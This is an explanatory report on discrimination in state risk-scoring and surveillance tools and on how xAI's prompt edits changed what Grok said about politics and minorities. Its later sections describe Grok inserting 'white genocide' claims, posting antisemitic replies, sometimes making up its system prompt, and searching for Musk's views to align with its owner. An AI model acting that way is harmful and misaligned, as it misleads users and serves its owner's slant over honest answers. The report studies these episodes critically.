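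Now the office trains its next model on these results. If it counts the 9,430 people it never checked as error-free because their files show no errors, the data will contain 6 errors among 1,000 foreigners and 5.4 among 9,000 citizens. Foreigners will appear to err ten times as often. If the office then allocates its next 570 checks in proportion to the errors found, foreigners will get 53% of them, which is 300 checks again, and the office will again find 6 errors among them. This repeats every year, so the data never show that the original prejudice was wrong.

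The result is worse if the new model ranks every foreigner above every citizen. The office will use all 570 checks on foreigners and find 11.4 errors, so the third model will learn from records that show no errors by citizens.

If the office had trained the model only on people it had checked, the data would have shown 6 errors in 300 checks for one group and 5.4 in 270 for the other. That is 2% in each, so the data would not have supported keeping the extra points. This works here because the office chose people at random within each group. Real inspectors follow tips and hunches, so the people they check are not a representative sample of either group. It is safer to choose some people at random each year.

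Comparing error rates is difficult even with random samples. The office would expect to find one error among 57 randomly chosen foreigners, which is too few to distinguish a 2% error rate from a 4% one. To do that reliably, it would have to check more than a thousand people in each group, and it has only a thousand foreign claimants. Amnesty International also objects to treating random samples as ground truth. Inspectors still decide what counts as an error, and one who suspects foreigners may record a foreigner's honest mistake as fraud but not do the same for other claimants.

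The case for the nationality points is stronger if the groups really differ. Suppose 4% of foreigners make errors, perhaps because the forms are in their second language. The biased score would then find 17.4 errors on average, against 12.5 for a lottery, but it would check 288 honest foreigners instead of 55. This is still targeting, because people face suspicion for their nationality. The accuracy of the statistic only changes how many errors the office finds. Clearer forms might well prevent more errors than the checks uncover.

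### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority did roughly what the invented office does. Its benefits department used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit applications to check manually, and from March 2016 to October 2018 one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. The authority's own officials designed the model and trained it on past applications that staff had classed as correct or incorrect. It was therefore open to the same feedback, although nobody has published figures showing how large the effect was.

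Officials also used nationality outside the model. After a tip that some 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals might be committing fraud, they pulled the records of all the roughly 6,000 applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

The consequences of being picked were disproportionate. Staff often stopped payments while they investigated. The authority read the law as all-or-nothing, so a missing document or a small unpaid contribution could cost parents the whole year's benefit. It demanded tens of thousands of euros back from people who had made a minor mistake or none. Families lost homes and jobs and spent years in debt. Courts took more than a thousand children from affected families into care, although Statistics Netherlands later found no sign that the scandal had made such orders more likely.

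The Dutch data protection authority reported in July 2020 that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The benefits department had a plausible reason to check residence, since eligibility depends partly on living in the country lawfully, but the regulator found that it did not need nationality to score risk. That December a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed ministers, parliament, the tax authority and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021, and the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million at the end of that year. In 2022 the government acknowledged institutional racism at the tax authority. Recognised victims received at least €30,000 and had debts cancelled. The state has recognised more than 40,000 parents, many of whom waited years for a full settlement.

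The score didn't cause all of this. In some of the best-known cases, officials stopped payments to hundreds of families who used the same childminding agency in 2014, before the model included the nationality indicator. The indicator helped determine who was investigated, but a harsh repayment rule determined what happened to them next. Under a gentler rule, the same discrimination would have led to thousands of annoying letters. The authority would still have ruined families under the existing rule if it had chosen whom to investigate by lottery, but it would not have singled out foreigners.

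Australia's Robodebt scheme came close to that last possibility. It matched benefit records against income data by fixed rules, with no AI and no ethnic variable, and wrongly accused about 400,000 people of misreporting their earnings. A royal commission traced the design to an assumption that everyone on benefits was a potential cheat. Amnesty International lists the scheme as an example of risk profiling. It was certainly hostile to welfare claimants, a group defined by receiving benefits rather than by ethnicity.

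### Nationality in visa decisions

Visa officials have a better reason than benefits officials to ask about nationality, because they need it to tell whether somebody requires a visa. In 2015 Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, went further and began using a "streaming tool" that rated visa applications red, amber or green, partly by nationality. The department kept a secret list of nationalities it considered risky. Officers gave red applications more scrutiny and refused them far more often.

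The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the legal group Foxglove went to court, arguing that officers refused more people from listed countries because of the red ratings, and that the Home Office then treated those refusals as a reason to keep the countries on the list. The Home Office replied that officers decided every case themselves. In a report published in early 2020, the independent inspector of borders was not convinced that the tool was separate from the decision.

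The case never reached judgment. In August 2020 the Home Office withdrew the tool and promised to redesign it. In the meantime, it said, it would sort applications by facts about the person, such as previous travel, and not by nationality. It did not accept that it had discriminated. Unlike the Dutch parents, applicants therefore got no official finding, and no court examined how many refusals the red ratings had caused.

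The Dutch foreign ministry uses a similar score for short-stay visas, based on seven characteristics, including nationality. A higher score makes closer examination more likely. Amnesty International distinguishes between using nationality as an eligibility criterion and using it as a risk criterion. Checking whether Surinamese citizens need a visa is applying the rule, but an officer who examines a Surinamese applicant more closely because other Surinamese people are thought to have overstayed is judging the applicant by a group.

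Amnesty concludes from this that the score distinguishes people by race in practice. That step is less secure, because it depends on which countries are listed. It is stronger if most of them have populations of African or Asian descent than if the list is mixed, and Amnesty names only Suriname in its argument. But whichever countries are listed, applicants can still object that they had nothing to do with other people's overstays.

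In *Automated Discrimination*, a report for the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, Chiusi (2026) describes a much wider set of tools in Britain today. The Home Office is testing or using AI to estimate asylum seekers' ages, summarise their interviews and search the phones of people who arrive irregularly. One tool rates planned marriages green or red, with red marking a possible sham. Officials use another, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), to help decide which cases to take up and how.

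Chiusi concludes that these systems encode discrimination into border control. The evidence for some of them is thin, largely because the Home Office has limited what is public. Officials cite national security when they refuse requests for information, and in at least one instance the authorities pressed a researcher to withdraw published findings. More is known about the marriage tool. Some years ago the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained an equality assessment showing that the tool sent couples with Greek, Albanian, Bulgarian or Romanian partners for investigation unusually often. The department has kept most of the criteria secret, so outsiders can't tell whether that result came from a proxy, a real difference in sham marriages, or old enforcement records.

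Amnesty International wants states to ban all risk profiling in policing, migration and social security, arguing that discrimination is built into the method. The invented office supports much of this argument. Its bias was invisible in its own results, and it would have struggled to measure the true error rates even if it had wanted to. Amnesty also found very little published evidence that such scores work. But the claim that discrimination is built into the method is too strong. A score that left out nationality and its obvious proxies, learned from random checks, and led at most to a phone call would be hard to describe as an attack on anyone. Few governments have published enough to show that their scores meet these conditions.

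### Face scans and raid maps in the United States

US immigration agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the border agency CBP, both part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). An agent points the phone at somebody's face, and the app searches government databases for a match. It uses technology from the Japanese company NEC, according to *Mobile Fortify* (2026), an advisory from Just Futures Law, a group of immigration lawyers. Straight Arrow News' *Facial recognition app gives ICE access to 200 million images* gave an early figure for the number of images the app can search. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026), which drew on federal records, reported that the databases hold more than 1.2 billion images.

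A bigger database is more likely to include the person being searched for, but also more likely to include a stranger who looks similar. If software wrongly matches two different people once in ten million comparisons, a search through 200 million strangers' faces would produce about 20 false candidates, and a search through 1.2 billion would produce 120. The software can show only the closest candidates, but someone must decide how similar they have to be. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted by Straight Arrow News, worries that ICE may accept a less accurate system because any "match" provides a formal reason to detain someone. This is a suspicion about ICE's motive, and no document supports it so far.

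ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement) is a tool made by the data analysis company Palantir. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, which drew on internal ICE material and an official's sworn testimony, reported in January 2026 that the tool fills a map with possible deportation targets, opens a dossier on each, and gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address. The score measures how likely the person is to live there, not how dangerous they are. The digital rights group EFF pointed out that some of the addresses come from the federal health department, whose programmes include Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. 404 Media later published the tool's manual in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*. In October, Kimery (2026) reported in *ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery* that ICE had analysed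 voter data on a mass scale and planned to move the enriched records into ELITE.

DHS spokeswoman Tricia McLaughlin said repeatedly in 2025 that ICE targets people for being in the country illegally, not for their skin colour, race or ethnicity. This is a fair description of part of the work. If a judge has ordered a named man to leave the country and agents go to his address, they are acting on his legal status. A tool that finds the address may intrude badly on his privacy without targeting his ethnic group. The map filters that 404 Media lists include "Location" and "Operations". No published evidence shows a filter for ethnicity, although the "Bios & IDs" heading could easily cover nationality.

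The defence is much weaker once agents stop acting on specific addresses. ICE uses ELITE to find places where many people it might detain could be living, and Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain* describes agents being deployed by neighbourhood rather than on certainty about a particular address. If a neighbourhood has 6,000 people and the map shows 300 possible targets, agents who stop people in the street will meet 19 people who are not on the map for every one who is. Because immigration status isn't visible, they need some other way to choose whom to stop.

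Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, make the same point about the scans in Minnesota, where DHS sent thousands of agents in early 2026. Agents did not know people's status when they first met them, so they collected identifying information from citizens and immigrants alike. A scan can establish status only after an agent has chosen someone to scan, and the three writers say agents chose people by race and by going to places they took for immigrant spaces. They write as advocates for Black migrants, and their article draws on a submission to a United Nations expert. Their argument about who gets scanned does not depend on the technology's accuracy. They also claim that face recognition is less accurate on darker skin, but this rests on older research into other companies' products, so it does not establish how often Mobile Fortify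 misidentifies people.

Migrant advocacy groups sued in July 2025, accusing ICE of indiscriminately targeting people of colour. A federal judge temporarily barred agents in the Los Angeles area from stopping people solely because of their apparent ethnicity, language or accent, the kind of place they were in or the work they did. The government asked for the order to be lifted, arguing that agents could consider such factors together, and the Supreme Court suspended it that September. The government's argument is hard to reconcile with the spokeswoman's statement, because a government that asks to keep ethnicity among its grounds for suspicion is using it, at least sometimes, to decide whom to stop.

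The scans may soon spread beyond federal agents. Cox (2026), in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reports a plan to give potentially more than a thousand agencies an app that scans a person's face to check their immigration status. Local police stop people for broken tail lights and noise complaints, so if they stop some groups more than others, they would also check those groups more often for deportation.

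### Does it matter that a human decides?

Agencies in all three countries have responded to criticism by saying that software only advises. In the US, federal policy defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is "a principal basis" for a significant decision. High-impact AI requires extra safeguards, including impact assessments and a chance for people to appeal. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, explains that DHS has kept several immigration tools out of this category by arguing that staff do not rely fully on the output.

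She mainly objects that nobody can review an output without being influenced by it. That argument is too broad, because a colleague's memo or an anonymous tip also influences whoever reads it. Her example of the surveillance towers on the border is more convincing. The software in a tower flags shapes that are probably people and alerts agents, who can't watch the whole border and so go where the alerts direct them. Agents can decide not to arrest the person they find, but they don't review the people the software didn't flag.

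The same is true of the invented benefits office, even with a perfectly fair reviewer who clears every honest claimant and never looks at nationality. She still receives 300 foreigners' files and 270 citizens' files, finds 6 errors among the foreigners and 5.4 among the citizens, and sends the same misleading totals back for training. The 294 honest foreigners have all been through an investigation by the time she clears them. A human reviewer can correct mistakes about individuals but can't undo a biased choice of whom to investigate.

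How much a reviewer can correct depends on time, information and how hard it is to disagree. Dutch officials who examined high-scoring benefit applications weren't told why the model had picked each one, so they had to look for something wrong without knowing what. Documents that Privacy International obtained in 2024 show that British caseworkers had to write an explanation if they rejected a recommendation from IPIC, but not if they accepted it. The Home Office says that a person reviews every recommendation, which can be true even if the design makes it easier to accept one than to reject it.

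With Mobile Fortify, there may be hardly any human review. A coalition letter organised by EPIC (2025), a privacy group, says that ICE treats a match as a definitive finding of immigration status. The most recent DHS policy the group knew of forbids using face recognition as the sole basis for enforcement. If the letter is right, ICE is breaking a rule that DHS, its parent department, wrote to keep a human decision in the process.

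### Who gets scanned in South Wales

British police have a similar phone tool, and figures from Wales show the officer's choice separately from the software's. An officer in South Wales can photograph somebody in the street and compare the face with police images, which the forces call operator-initiated facial recognition. A Gwent Police legal paper covering both Gwent Police and South Wales Police gives the example of finding people wanted on a warrant.

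The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026) found that Black and Asian people accounted for almost one in four uses of the tool in South Wales but only 7% of the population. At 24% of scans, they were scanned at about four times the rate of everyone else, who made up 93% of the population and received 76% of scans.

A flaw in the matching software could not have produced that disparity, because an officer chooses whom to photograph before the software runs. Officers may have suspected Black and Asian people more readily. They may also have patrolled city centres, where the population is younger and more mixed than in the region as a whole, or followed descriptions of suspects. A fairer analysis would compare the people scanned with the people present where officers were patrolling, and would also compare the share of scans in each group that found someone wanted. If scans of Black and Asian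 people found wanted persons much less often, that would suggest officers were scanning them on weaker grounds.

The software does matter in another way, because it makes identity checks faster. Officers used to have to question a stranger or take them to a police station. A check now takes seconds, so an officer with a faint suspicion has less reason to let it go. In November 2026 London's Metropolitan Police announced a trial with 100 officers. That month the Home Office promised legislation and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). A watchdog that tested only the algorithm's accuracy would miss what happened in South Wales.

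### Lavender

In all these cases, a score can lead at worst to destitution, detention or deportation. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported, in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, that the Israeli army had used a score to choose whom to kill. Six intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza said a system called Lavender rated almost every resident there from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

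As the officers described it, Lavender worked like any other score learned from data. Its developers gave it data on known militants, and it checked everyone else for the same features, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones and addresses. In wartime, many people change address because their homes have been bombed. One officer said the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom he did not regard as fighters. Including them would have led the system to flag civilians who communicated as those employees did.

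Someone also had to set the threshold, and the officers said it was lowered when commanders wanted more targets. They said the system marked as many as 37,000 people in the early weeks of the war. A check on a sample had found the system right about 90% of the time. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 would not have been militants even by the army's own definition. Officers said they typically spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said that rules early in the war allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant, and that the army preferred to strike people at home.

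Lavender needed no variable for ethnicity because the army applied it to a population that was almost entirely Palestinian. Similarly, most of the rules in Xinjiang's policing platform did not mention religion or ethnicity. Lavender's aim was different, because the law of war allows an army to attack enemy fighters. A score that found only fighters would not by itself target Palestinians as a group. The officers' account is damning because it describes loose training labels, a movable threshold and 20-second reviews, which together placed a whole population under suspicion and left little protection for people the system misidentified.

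The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts examined each target independently. Some of this could be consistent with the officers' account, since a system can score people and leave the formal approval to an analyst. The denial of prediction is harder to accept. In a lecture at Tel Aviv University in February 2023, a data science officer from the army's signals intelligence unit had described software that started from known members of a group, calculated what they had in common, and ranked other people by resemblance. He also stressed that people made the decisions.

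No outside investigator has examined Lavender, so the figures of 37,000 people flagged, 90% accuracy and 20 seconds per review come only from the officers' accounts. In November 2024 a United Nations special committee criticised Israel's use of AI-assisted targeting with minimal human oversight, but Israel does not cooperate with the committee, which had no access to the software. In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli database that in May listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then. The army disputed the figures without saying which were wrong. The figures suggest that fighters were a small minority of the dead, but they don't separate people killed because of a score from those killed in the rest of the bombing.

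## How have owners changed what chatbots say about groups and politics?

The owner of a chatbot can change what millions of people read about a party or a minority all at once, whereas a biased risk score harms people one case at a time. The best-documented changes concern Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk also owned the social network X, where users tagged Grok to settle arguments, so many of its answers were public. xAI is now part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which listed on the stock market in June 2026.

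### Instructions, training and sources

Owners can change a chatbot's answers by editing its system prompt. Lucas Hansen, co-founder of CivAI, a non-profit that informs the public about AI's abilities and dangers, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, that this can work quickly, without a full update. The public can read the prompt if the company publishes it. Some chatbots will also recite their prompt when asked, though they sometimes make it up.

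Fine-tuning takes longer, usually days or weeks, because developers have to prepare the examples, train the model and test it. In 2024 the researcher David Rozado showed that fine-tuning can shift a model's political leaning. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) cites this result as a reason to worry about reference works written by a single AI system. Nobody can read the change afterwards, because it is spread over billions of numbers, so outsiders have to infer it from the model's answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Grok's replies about abortion had changed between releases but could not establish why.

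Developers can also amplify a single concept inside a finished model. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic, a rival of xAI, found the activity inside a model that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge and turned it up. When asked how to spend $10, the resulting chatbot recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Changing a model this way is much more work than adding a sentence to a prompt, and it leaves no text for outsiders to inspect.

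Many chatbots search the web before they answer and write from what they find, so the choice of sources affects their answers. An owner can decide which sites the search covers and which results come first, or instruct the chatbot to treat certain publishers as unreliable. These changes take effect immediately. Users can see the links a chatbot cites, but not the ones it left out. Sources also shape the model during its original training, which takes months, and few companies disclose what text they used.

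### The instruction about Musk and Trump

In February 2025, X users noticed that Grok's system prompt, which xAI let them read, had a new instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Grok could follow it by leaving out the evidence against both men, without having to call either of them honest. A user who saw only the answer would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

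*xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He said the employee thought the change would help and had not checked with anyone. xAI removed the line after people pointed it out. When Nolan put the question to Grok for her story, the reply was that Musk does amplify disinformation.

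Babuschkin also said that Musk "was not involved at any point". Nobody outside the company can check that, and xAI did not name the employee. If his account is true, it is still troubling, because one employee could stop Grok from using a whole category of evidence about the company's owner and a sitting president without anyone else's approval.

### "White genocide" in unrelated answers

On 14 May 2025 an X user asked Grok to confirm the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary, and Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa. It did the same when users asked about Medicaid and about a streaming service changing its name. "White genocide" refers to a claim that white South African farmers are victims of genocide, which journalists, courts and human rights groups widely dispute. Grok often called the claim highly debated and sometimes cited statistics on farm murders, but it still presented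 an accusation against Black South Africans as an open question.

xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok account that replies on X. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke the company's policies, according to the statement that VentureBeat reproduced. The explanation fits the strange form of the answers. A system prompt accompanies every question, so a badly worded instruction about South Africa can surface in a reply about baseball. Two computer scientists interviewed by 404 Media had already suspected the prompt, because editing it is the fastest way to change a chatbot if one doesn't care what happens to its other answers.

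The Decoder (2025) reported that the company restored the earlier prompt and promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on each change. It would add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, since someone had bypassed the existing process. It would also set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

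xAI did not say who had made the change or publish the exact words. Grok itself blamed "some rogue employee" in a reply to one user, and the quotation spread widely, but a chatbot has no special knowledge of how its owner runs the company. It writes a plausible answer, often from the same news reports as everyone else. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, often shares claims about violence and discrimination against white people there, and he did so again the day after the incident. Days earlier the US government had admitted a group of white South Africans as refugees. These circumstances give several people a possible motive and identify none of them.

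There is good evidence that somebody intended a political result, because an instruction to answer a political question in a particular way does not get into a prompt through poor data or careless testing. It is not known whether that person acted for the owner, guessed what the owner would like, or had their own purpose.

### The antisemitic posts

In June 2025 Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media". On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved it significantly. According to PolitiFact, the company added two instructions to the published prompt that weekend. They told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives the fuller wording, which required such claims to be substantiated. Soon afterwards Grok told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited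 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group.

On 8 July Grok began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". xAI suspended its replies that evening. Musk first attributed the posts to Grok being "too compliant to user prompts". Something similar had happened in 2016, when users taught Microsoft's Twitter chatbot, Tay, to post racist and pro-Nazi messages. Microsoft took it offline within a day.

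Three days later xAI gave a different account and apologised for what it called "horrific behavior". According to the company, as reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a software update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July accidentally brought old instructions back into use, and they stayed live for 16 hours. Staff removed and restored lines one at a time and found three that caused the trouble. One told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging.

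None of these lines mentions Jews. Under the mechanism xAI described, a chatbot that matches the tone of a thread and tries to keep people engaged will add more hatred if several people have already posted it. Something similar happened on Facebook in Myanmar, where ranking software spread hateful posts because people reacted to them. This mechanism explains replies in hateful threads well, but it is less convincing for the Nazi references that, as Engadget notes, Grok sometimes produced unprompted.

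xAI said it had deleted the old code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt. It has not explained how an update came to revive abandoned instructions, or why nobody caught the effect before release. There is no evidence that anyone there wanted praise for Hitler. But the company had deliberately told Grok that weekend to be less afraid of politically incorrect claims, and the most provocative of the old lines asked for much the same thing. Describing the episode as a coding accident leaves out that choice. The restraint that followed was also brief. On 15 July xAI restored an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*.

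### Grok 4 looks up its owner's opinion

The same week, users of the new Grok 4 model found that it sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering. In *Grok*, the programmer Willison (2025) describes reproducing this on his first attempt. He asked Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Its displayed working showed that it searched X for Musk's posts containing words such as "Israel" or "Gaza". It retrieved 19 posts and ten web pages, then answered "Israel".

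Willison asked Grok for its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool. Neither contained an instruction to consult Musk or any other mention of him. The prompt included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy. Small changes in a question's wording also changed Grok's answers considerably. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, Grok ignored the one-word limit and produced a long comparison of both sides. Another user reported that Grok had searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine".

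Willison's best guess was that the model linked itself to xAI, and xAI to its owner, Musk, and so used his opinion as a guide to its own. He thought the behaviour was probably unintended. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, similarly suggested in The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* that Grok interpreted the question as asking whom xAI's leaders supported. In tests by the news agency AFP, carried by SpaceDaily, Grok referred to Musk on some questions but not on most. When asked about the New York mayoral election, it studied the polls and then warned that one Democrat's proposals "could conflict with Elon's vision".

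On 15 July xAI confirmed the guess, saying that the model, having no opinion of its own, looked for what xAI or Musk had said in order "to align itself with the company". xAI added a line to the prompt instructing Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Willison (2025) found a related edit in the published files, which instructed Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. When asked for its surname, Grok had been searching the web, finding the jokes about "MechaHitler", and giving that as its name. The published Grok 4 prompt reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025) also allows Grok to ignore a format that a user imposes to force a partisan answer.

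This is the best supported of xAI's four explanations, because outsiders had reached it from their own tests before the company commented. It also shows that an owner's politics can enter a chatbot's answers without anyone writing them in. Nobody outside xAI can tell whether the company had fine-tuned the model in a way that rewarded agreement with Musk. The added sentence doesn't settle this, because it tells the model to stop looking him up and would have been the same whatever had caused the behaviour.

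### What the New York Times measured

Individual answers don't show whether a chatbot's responses have shifted overall. In 2025 The New York Times tried to measure that. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, under the different system prompts xAI had used over the previous months. They used the interface for software developers, which let them supply each old prompt themselves. As far as possible, only the prompt varied, so the test comes much closer to isolating its effect than comparing old and new posts on X would.

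By 11 July, the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted by FlowingData (2025).

One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the May prompt, Grok declined to choose without neutral statistics. In June, Musk promised a fix after Grok told a user that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, which several studies support. Under the July prompt, Grok associated the left with more violent incidents. It also said on 8 July that the number of genders was potentially infinite, and on 11 July that there were two.

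The totals are weaker evidence of a push to the right than they appear. Suppose 22 answers moved right and 14 moved left, which fits the Times's description. If each of those 36 answers had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. The division by subject is more informative, because chance would be unlikely to move economic answers one way and social answers the other. The most informative comparison is with a version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses without these instructions. It answered the same questions much more neutrally, as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini did. The Decoder concludes that the public Grok's slant came from deliberate editorial choices. People at xAI did choose and publish the instructions, but that does not show that they wanted every resulting answer.

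An owner can control a chatbot's answer to one question much more easily than its whole outlook. According to WUSF (2025), when Grok gave misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, one of his regular themes. An instruction to be politically incorrect is far vaguer. How the model applies it to each question depends on patterns learned from an enormous amount of text that Musk did not write. On abortion, the instruction may simply have made Grok's left-leaning answer blunter.

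Fine-tuning could give an owner firmer control than a prompt, because a developer can train the model on thousands of examples instead of adding one phrase. The Times's result therefore shows only the limits of prompting, and a more patient owner might still succeed by fine-tuning.

### Grokipedia

On 27 October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, with about 885,000 articles. Musk had attacked Wikipedia as an extension of "legacy media propaganda" and promised to replace it with the truth. Grokipedia was easier for researchers to study than a chatbot, whose answers vary between conversations, because everyone who opens an article on a given day reads the same text. Researchers could also compare thousands of its articles with their Wikipedia counterparts.

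The comparison is limited because Wikipedia is not necessarily neutral. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) point out in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* that earlier research found its articles somewhat more negative about public figures on the right than about those on the left. A text to the right of Wikipedia might in principle be closer to the middle.

For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded nearly all of Grokipedia in its first days. More than half of the articles carried a notice that xAI had adapted them from Wikipedia. By the researchers' measure, those articles were 90% similar to the Wikipedia originals, and the rest were 77% similar. The notice was missing from 93% of articles on topics that Wikipedia's editors class as controversial. xAI had thus kept most of the less controversial material close to Wikipedia's text and had Grok rewrite the controversial material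 much more freely.

Grokipedia also cites more sites that Wikipedia's editors blacklist. Some 5.5% of its articles cited at least one, against 0.6% of the same articles on Wikipedia. It cited Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum, 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times. Using Wikipedia's own blacklist favours Wikipedia, and Triedman works part-time as a contractor for a branch of the foundation that runs it. But the pattern was similar under independent ratings of websites. The lowest-rated sites had three times the share of citations on Grokipedia that they have on Wikipedia, though that share is still tiny. The citations are stronger evidence that Grokipedia lacks a filter for such sites than of a deliberate effort to promote them.

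The article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former prime minister of Belgium, shows how a user's hostility can influence reference material. It cites a conversation in which a user asked Grok to find damaging information about him. Grok's answer included a warning that some of it was speculative, but a claim from that answer then appeared near the top of the article.

Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025), in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, compared 17,790 of Wikipedia's most heavily edited articles with their Grokipedia counterparts. They scored each cited news outlet from −1 (left) to 1 (right) and averaged the scores for each article. Grokipedia's articles fell into two groups, one that stayed close to Wikipedia and one whose sources shifted to the right, mainly on politics, history and religion. The study later appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, according to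 Trinity College Dublin. The scores reflect which outlets an article cites, not how it uses them, so an article that quotes a right-wing site to refute it would still count as having moved right.

Studies of the text itself support this. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) examined the opening passages of articles on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. Much of Grokipedia's framing followed Wikipedia's, but it treated particular people differently, and its articles on US politics contained more praise and less about controversy. Vlahos and colleagues had four AI models rate the neutrality of articles on 1,394 government members from around the world. The models rated 39% of the Grokipedia articles as biased, and 30% of the Wikipedia ones. Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians on the economic right and more critical of supporters of gay rights, while Wikipedia's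 somewhat favoured social liberals.

Grok, one of the four judges, also rated its own encyclopedia slightly less neutral, calling 66% of Grokipedia's articles neutral and 70% of Wikipedia's. The judges differed widely in strictness. Anthropic's Claude called only a quarter of all the articles neutral, while the Chinese model DeepSeek called 87% neutral, and no human readers checked their ratings. The judges' agreement that Grokipedia is less neutral is stronger evidence than any of the percentages.

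### Three explanations for the slant

None of this work explains why Grokipedia differs. Koch and Posztos tested three possible reasons in November 2026. Grokipedia might favour Republicans as a party, exaggerate each politician's existing ideology, or help the politicians Musk supports.

A classifier estimated, for each sentence in biographies of American politicians, how likely the author was to support conservatives and how likely to support liberals. An article's lean is the first figure minus the second, averaged over its sentences. For example, Wikipedia reports neutrally that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law restricting abortion. Grokipedia's version begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate", and those words raised the estimated chance that the author supported conservatives from almost zero to almost one.

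In February 2026, Grokipedia's biographies leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of 572 Republicans. The average shift was 0.126 to the right for the Republicans, compared with 0.001, practically nothing, for 590 Democrats. At first sight, this looks like party favouritism.

Koch and Posztos then compared the shift with each politician's record in Congress, using a standard score calculated from votes that runs from about −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative. On both encyclopedias, more conservative politicians had more conservative-sounding biographies, but on Grokipedia the lean rose about twice as fast. In the November data the shift between the two was roughly

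shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology score.

A firmly conservative Republican with a score of 0.5 shifts about 0.18 to the right. A Democrat at −0.3 hardly shifts, because the two terms cancel out, and a very liberal Democrat at −0.6 shifts about 0.07 to the left. Democrats hardly move on average because some go left and others right. Within each party, politicians with scores further to the right also shift further right, which is strong evidence that Grokipedia did not simply favour Republicans for their party. If it had, a moderate Republican would have gained as much as a hardliner.

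They conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum, perhaps because the model writes about each politician in the voice of that person's supporters. This seems mostly right, but the constant in the equation shows that Grokipedia also leans right. A politician with a score of zero moves 0.067 to the right, and the score that stays unchanged is well into Democratic territory. The result is hard to reconcile with the harsher treatment of social liberals that Vlahos and colleagues found. They studied politicians from many countries and asked about favourable treatment instead of political voice, which may explain the difference, but nobody has tested both on the same articles.

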